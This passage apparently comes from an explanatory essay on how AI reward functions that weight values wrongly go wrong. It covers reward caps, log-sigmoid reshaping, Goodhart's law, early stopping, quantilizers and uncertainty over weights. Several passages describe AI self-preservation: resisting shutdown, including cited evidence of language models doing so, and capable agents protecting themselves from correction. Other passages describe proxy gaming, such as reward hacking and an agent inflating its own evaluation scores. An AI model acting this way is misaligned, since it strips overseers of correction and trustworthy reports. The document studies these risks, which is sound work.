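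In programming experiments, Liu and colleagues also showed what happens when a reward omits a concern. They trained the same model to write programs that passed tests and kept within a length limit, with or without a third reward for code that ran without errors. On one set of contest problems, 29.7 per cent of the original model's programs failed to compile or crashed. After GDPO training, the figure was 13.2 per cent without the third reward and 2.5 per cent with it. The share of tests passed was almost the same with and without the third reward.

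Leaving out the concern for error-free code did not make the code as error-prone as possible, because a program that crashes usually fails its tests too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that doing worse on an omitted concern always frees resources for something else, but here it mostly did not. A stronger optimizer might find code that passes the tests but crashes in ordinary use, and then the omission would matter more.

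### Capping a reward before it misleads

Even with good weights, each reward may be a poor guide when it is very high. Developers often use reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a response. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied language models trained on a combination of reward models. Each reward model tracks quality up to a certain score, beyond which pushing the score higher makes responses worse. The paper found that this point depends considerably on how the reward models are correlated, so testing each one alone could give the wrong limit for its score.

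Moskovitz and colleagues propose keeping each reward within the range where it is useful. Suppose a reward for detail tracks quality up to a score of 6 but mostly rewards padding above that. The training program treats 6 as a cap, raising the weight on detail when the model scores below it and lowering the weight when the model scores above it. These changing weights are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximizing one quantity while holding others to a limit. The team reports that this improved the models' performance in evaluations, and also describes a way to search for the caps during a single training run.

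A cap stops a reward from increasing past a set point, so developers no longer need to find a single set of weights that works throughout training. This fixes a flaw in the form of the original rewards, which keep rising after quality stops improving. Developers still have to put the cap in the right place. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses capping as a baseline for its own method, finds the cap by training models to maximize a reward and plotting the results against a more trusted "gold" model. It repeats this several times and keeps the most conservative cap. This works when there is a trustworthy measure of quality. If a system can mislead its evaluators, the plot could be wrong.

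A later paper, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), combines caps and fixed weights. Soft objectives have fixed weights, while each hard objective has a multiplier that rises when the model violates its constraint and can't fall below zero. If safety were a hard objective and helpfulness a soft one, the weight on safety would rise whenever the model violated the safety constraint, and keep rising until the model met it.

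### Favouring the weakest reward

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed another change of form, in which each reward passes through a log-sigmoid function before the rewards are added. This turns a score *s* into −ln(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). High scores end up close to zero, so raising them further adds almost nothing to the total, while very low scores stay almost unchanged.

Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. Adding the raw scores favours the first, by 3 to 2. After the transformation, the first response scores −0.02 − 1.31 = −1.33 and the second −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63, so training favours the second. For the first response, a small improvement in harmlessness now adds about 40 times as much to the total as an equal improvement in helpfulness. If a developer mistakenly gave helpfulness ten times the weight, improving harmlessness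 would still add about four times as much.

Even with this protection, the same tenfold error would lead training to choose the helpful but harmful first response again, because its total is −1.49 and the second response's is −3.45. The transformation also depends on where each reward has its zero. If the harmlessness scale were shifted up by 5, the first response would score 4 on both rewards and nothing would seem to need improvement. The transformation is also almost linear for very low scores, so a model doing badly on two rewards would still trade one for the other at a nearly constant rate.

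The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the remedies for optimization that systematically exploits small flaws in a proxy. But capping a reward or reshaping it with a log-sigmoid does not protect something people care about if no reward measures it.

### Does changing one value move the others?

Correcting a weight would be easier if developers could change one value in a model without changing the others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested whether they can, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as security, power and hedonism. They built 29,568 examples, covering 12 countries and 11 areas of social life, in which someone takes an action that supports or violates a value. A model rates each action on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to change one value.

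Researchers tried to make four models value security more, and power, stimulation or hedonism less, by adding two, four or eight examples to the prompt. With one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they also tried further training. For each value, they recorded how much the model's ratings shifted in every example. Their "tax" measures how strongly the shifts in different values are correlated. It is higher if security and tradition, for instance, tend to change together than if they change in different examples.

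Chen and Shen found that the same gain in the target value could come with different amounts of movement in other values. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most with others. When they tried to weaken stimulation in GPT-4o mini, it grew stronger instead. In the training experiments on power, they write that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, achieved more than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. But in their figures, the largest gain was 0.125 with preference optimization and 0.029 with fine-tuning, at taxes of 0.131 and 0.112 respectively.

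The size of the tax is hard to interpret. Prompts against hedonism shifted Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by 0.65 to 0.83 and GPT-4o mini by 0.02 to 0.06, yet the tax was nearly the same, at 0.12 or 0.13 for Gemini and 0.13 or 0.14 for GPT-4o mini. If the tax were mainly a side effect of pushing against hedonism, it should have been larger for Gemini, which shifted more than ten times as far. The correlations may also be weak. The published formula would give at least 1 if it counted each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the reported figures must leave that out. On that reading, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between the shifts in two values.

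Chen and Shen deliberately changed the strength of one value, so any lasting shift in the others would be an unintended reweighting. But their tax doesn't measure the size of such a shift. Two values could rise together in half the examples and fall together in the other half. That would produce a high tax without changing their average strength. The models also judged one action at a time and never had to divide a budget. The study gives developers a reason to check the other values whenever they adjust one, but it provides little evidence about what a powerful system would sacrifice.

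### Losing the balance during a long task

*BioBlue*, by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, asks models to divide a budget. The table compares an even split with three individual runs of the paper's 100-step task, which has two logarithmic totals. The comparison leaves out the penalty for imbalance. Two of the runs included a hint to keep the totals balanced.

| Run | Final totals | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
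| Even split | 615 and 615 | 337.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the hint | 659 and 571 | 336.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, without the hint | 1,076 and 154 | 254.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, with the hint | 125 and 1,105 | 236.0 |

The first of the three runs resembles a slight reweighting and loses almost nothing. In the second, the model split its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into one total. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 there and would have earned 6.3 in the other total. An agent with logarithmic values would do this only if it weighted the total it favored nearly seven times as heavily as the other, and even more heavily once the penalty is counted. Since the run began with nearly even splits, this looks more like a change in how the model was choosing than a fixed error in its weights.

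In another task, the models had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100. Neither model had much trouble with a single quantity, but with two, each model sometimes pushed one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity under control while raising the second by ever larger amounts, until it was almost 11,000 above the target. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, and each unit above the target lost 10 points at every step. A unit added at step 35 would therefore earn 1 point and lose about 660 by the end. Reweighting could explain this behavior only if the model overvalued consumption more than six-hundredfold.

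The study shows that such collapses happen but not how common they are, since it has only ten runs per model and task and gives no overall failure rates. It also doesn't establish whether they come from a habit of repeating past actions or from the models' values. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on linear sums of rewards teaches models to favour one objective, and note that early work on training a helpful and harmless assistant weighted the two goals linearly. They propose using logarithmic rewards or rewards with set points instead. If linear rewards are the cause, models trained on these alternatives should keep balancing their objectives for longer.

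## Does weaker optimization, or doubt about the weights, make the error safer?

An AI with the wrong weights may help people at first. While some resources are unused, it can promote every value at once, and it sacrifices one value for another only when those resources run out. Stopping the AI early, or having it search less hard, might therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm. Making the AI unsure of its weights might also help.

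### Why true value can rise and then fall

Suppose people value *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the units spent on A and B, while the AI values 10*a* + *b*. Of 100 units, A and B start with 20 each and 60 are idle. The AI improves its score in small steps, changing each amount in proportion to its weight, so it adds ten units to A for every one to B. When the idle units run out, A has 74.5 and B has 25.5, and true value has risen from 60 to 125.5. From then on, the AI can gain only by moving units from B to A. Each unit it moves lowers true value by 1, until A has everything and true value is 100.

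*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. A policy is an AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward rises fastest in one direction. The angle between two rewards' directions measures how different the rewards are, and when the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

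If training starts inside the polytope and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy raises both at first. Each time training reaches a new face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may then fall. In the example, the angle is about 58 degrees, and the face is the line where all 100 units are in use.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such declines occur in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a random one. Most of these blends still rewarded or penalized everything that the true reward did, so many of the declines probably came from wrong proportions or added concerns rather than omissions.

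*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a similar pattern in language models trained against a reward model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of their environment, distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, which tend to appear in turn as optimization increases. The last, in which other agents manipulate the proxy, is especially hard to observe while optimization is weak. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence that a strong one will behave well.

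### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. It requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the training program divides the rate at which the proxy is rising by the fastest rate at which it could rise if no face were in the way. The program stops when this ratio drops below the sine of the largest possible angle, because some reward within that angle of the proxy would then start to fall.

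In the example, the ratio is 1 until the idle units run out, then drops to 0.63, which is the sine of about 39 degrees. If the angle could be as large as 58 degrees, which has a sine of 0.85, the AI stops when the idle units run out, where true value peaks at 125.5. If people knew that the angle was below 39 degrees, the AI would continue. That would be correct, because anyone whose values were that close to the AI's would also prefer A to B.

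Stopping there helps people who want a balance even more. For people with logarithmic values and equal weights, a split of 74.5 to 25.5 is as bad as wasting about 13 of the 100 units, while giving everything to A is as bad as wasting all 100.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. It is pessimistic because it stops when any possible true reward would fall, even if most would rise. If the AI's weights of 10 to 1 were right, stopping at 74.5 to 25.5 would give a score of 771 instead of 1,000.

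The rule also fails if the assumed limit on the angle is too low, and critics argue that nobody has such a limit in the cases that matter most. When British officials in India paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. The reward might have seemed close to what the officials wanted before the farms existed, but it didn't roughly match afterward. The angle depends on every possible situation, including ones that nobody has encountered, so two rewards can agree in everyday life and still be far apart.

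Neth suggests a rule called "chill optimization", which needs no angle. People build the best proxy they can and let the AI pursue it until true value starts to fall. Then they stop the AI, try to build a better proxy, and repeat. They must be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it. In the example, they would stop the AI as soon as it began taking units from B, and might then give B more weight. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, and if all the resources were in use from the start, true value might fall immediately.

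Neth acknowledges that a fall in true value can be hard to detect. Its effects may be delayed, and people may not know whether the AI caused it. If the AI moved one unit a day and people noticed each loss 20 days late, B would fall to 5.5 units before they acted.

People also need an AI that lets them switch it off. The AI in the example gains 9 points from each further unit it moves, so its own values give it a reason to resist. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it isn't clear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every situation.

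### Choosing at random among good options

An AI could also optimize less strongly from the outset. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, explains that the options might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The AI can then do better than people usually do while seldom doing anything bizarre.

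Suppose an AI weights A 10 to 1 over B and considers every split of 100 units equally likely beforehand. The tenth of the splits that it scores highest give B at most 10 units, and 5 on average. The last column of the table gives the resource-equivalent loss for people with logarithmic values who weight A and B equally, including the risk of an unlucky draw.

| How the AI chooses | Average units for B | AI's average score | Loss |
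|---|---|---|---|
| Any split at random | 50 | 550 | 26% |
| From the top half | 25 | 775 | 26% |
| From the top tenth | 5 | 955 | 63% |
| From the top hundredth | 0.5 | 995.5 | 88% |
| The best split | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

For the top tenth, the average of ln *b* is 1.30 and the average of ln *a* is 4.55. An ideal planner could match their sum with 37.4 units, so the loss is about 63 per cent. These people would be better off with a random split. Choosing from the top half is no worse for them than a random split, because they like a split of 70 to 30 exactly as much as one of 30 to 70.

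If the AI's weights were right, choosing from the top tenth would lose only 4.5 per cent of the best score. But both the protection and the loss in score depend on the original set of options. Suppose people's usual choices give B between 40 and 60 units, all equally likely. The top tenth then leaves B with about 41 units, and people who want an even split lose less than 2 per cent. If the AI's weights were right, however, the choice would score 631 instead of 1,000. *Embedded Agency* asks where people would get a set of options they could trust.

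Taylor proved that choosing from the top tenth causes, on average, at most ten times the harm of choosing from the whole set, because no option becomes more than ten times as likely. In the example, 1 per cent of all splits leave B with less than one unit, and the quantilizer picks one of these 10 per cent of the time. No other strategy that limits harm in this way achieves a higher average score.

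The limit is weaker over a series of decisions. An AI that makes ten decisions, each from the top tenth of its options, could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A quantilizer's guarantee is most valuable when the AI's score could hide enormous losses. The online essay *when to use quantilization* points out that when hidden losses are limited, choosing the best-scoring option may give a better guarantee. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the original set of options gives any guarantee. If concerns add up and each has a limited range, a small reweighting can cause only a limited loss, so weakening the optimizer could do more harm than good.

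*explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that is almost as good: draw several options at random and take the best. With ten draws, B would get 9.1 units on average. The paper also compares quantilizers with a common step in chatbot training that penalizes a model for moving too far from an earlier version. This penalty gives weaker protection if a few responses have extremely high scores. A model could produce them so rarely that the penalty stayed small, yet still raise its average score enormously while adding little true value.

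A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a real quantilizer an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, says that limiting the amount of optimization is probably not worthwhile, because it weakens an AI's planning for good purposes as well as bad ones. The survey rates training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon more highly, and reports that this prevented language models from cheating through multi-step plans. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found milder declines in short-sighted agents.

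### Does doubt make an AI hedge?

An AI that doubts its weights still won't divide its resources if every possibility it considers is linear. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people value 10*a* + *b* and a 40 per cent chance that they value *a* + 10*b*. The average weight on A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the average weight on B is 4.6. The AI therefore maximizes 6.4*a* + 4.6*b* and gives A all 100 units, as it would if it were certain of those weights. If the possibilities used ln *a* and ln *b* instead, the same average weights would give A about 58 units and B about 42.

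In Stuart Armstrong's 2019 essay *When Goodharting is optimal*, a robot goes left forever because the left square is slightly more likely to be correct. Armstrong argues that this can be reasonable even for someone who wants the robot on the right, if they don't yet know which square it will consider more likely. If the chances are equal, a robot that commits to the likelier square gives this person an even chance of the full reward. With linear values, that is as good as a guaranteed half, and better than having the robot walk back and forth, which wastes turns moving between squares.

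Someone with logarithmic values would reject this gamble, since losing it would leave them with nothing. Even with linear values, the gamble is unfair if the true goal usually gets a lower probability than its rivals. Armstrong thinks this is typical, because true goals are complicated and learning methods often favour simple ones.

Armstrong also recommends putting the candidate goals on a common scale, so that goals that produce large numbers don't dominate the average. He concludes that people shouldn't be unduly afraid of optimization if the AI averages over the rescaled candidates, includes the true goal without unfairly lowering its probability, and accounts for any diminishing returns. He thinks giving the true goal a fair probability is the hardest condition to meet. If some conditions fail, the damage is smaller when the same actions serve several goals and larger when goals directly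 oppose each other, as when one candidate values happy lives and another values only the absence of suffering.

An AI can hedge even among linear goals if it prepares for the worst case instead of averaging. With the two candidates above, an even split scores 550 whichever is correct, while any other split scores less on one of them. But giving everything to A would score higher on average, at 640. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training objective for this, which seeks the policy that does best under the worst reward within a given angle of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward. It trains a second network to help estimate how often the policy takes each action, rather than calculating this exactly.

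Doubt can also give an AI a reason to ask which goal is correct. The AI that gives one goal a 60 per cent chance of being correct and the other 40 per cent could score 1,000 instead of an average of 640 if it learned the answer, so it would give up as many as 36 units to find out. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could show when training needs more information about the true reward. Doubt might also make an AI more willing to let people stop it, as long as it believed it could learn something about what they wanted from their decision.

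### Must a wrong objective end in catastrophe?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. Training never fully achieves its objective, because networks are finite, data are incomplete and the search stops short of the best solution. The objective is also always an imperfect proxy for what developers want, because human preferences are vague and depend on context.

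The effect of this gap depends on how common extreme cases are. Maier and colleagues draw on work that includes Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Stronger optimization keeps helping if extremely good options are more common than extremely large gaps. If extremely large gaps are more common, the highest-scoring options are mostly those that the proxy overrates, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions.

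Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, and expect capable agents to protect themselves from correction as they pursue the wrong goal. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting what the model can represent. But if the point where harm begins is unknown, nobody can be sure that a particular limit comes before it.

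Their argument is weaker against a pure reweighting. They expect the gap to grow in respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained, which applies to omitted concerns, but a reweighting still rewards every concern. If the levels of A and B varied independently among the options, choosing those with a high 10*a* + *b* would leave B, on average, at least as high as choosing at random. B falls when the two concerns compete for resources, because more A then means less B. Maier and colleagues could reply that training seldom produces a pure reweighting, since incomplete data can lead a model to omit some important features as well as overweight others.

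*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information. Under a further condition, it also proves that even a proxy containing very little information can improve on today's world if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

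Specifying the weights alone takes very little information. If the correct ratio between two concerns lies between 1,000 to 1 and 1 to 1,000, four bits are enough to specify it to within a factor of two. When values are added together, this precision guarantees at least half of the best feasible value. Nearly all the information needed to specify the objective must therefore be for its other parts, such as what counts as happiness and how concerns combine.

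Cross and colleagues prove that even the smallest misspecification allows some catastrophic proxy, but they describe the proxy they construct as not particularly natural. Among proxies that meet strong conditions, they expect the most natural ones to be well aligned with people.

An AI's low weight on something harmful can even protect people. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers a software agent that cares slightly about its score in performance evaluations. To raise the score, it has to give up useful work, so it can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. Suppose an hour of useful work is worth 1 to the agent and an hour spent raising its score is worth 0.2. If its values are linear, it spends no time on its score. But if many other agents neglect useful work and cause widespread losses, useful work may earn less. Once an hour of it is worth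 less than 0.2, the agent spends all its time on its score, although its weights haven't changed.
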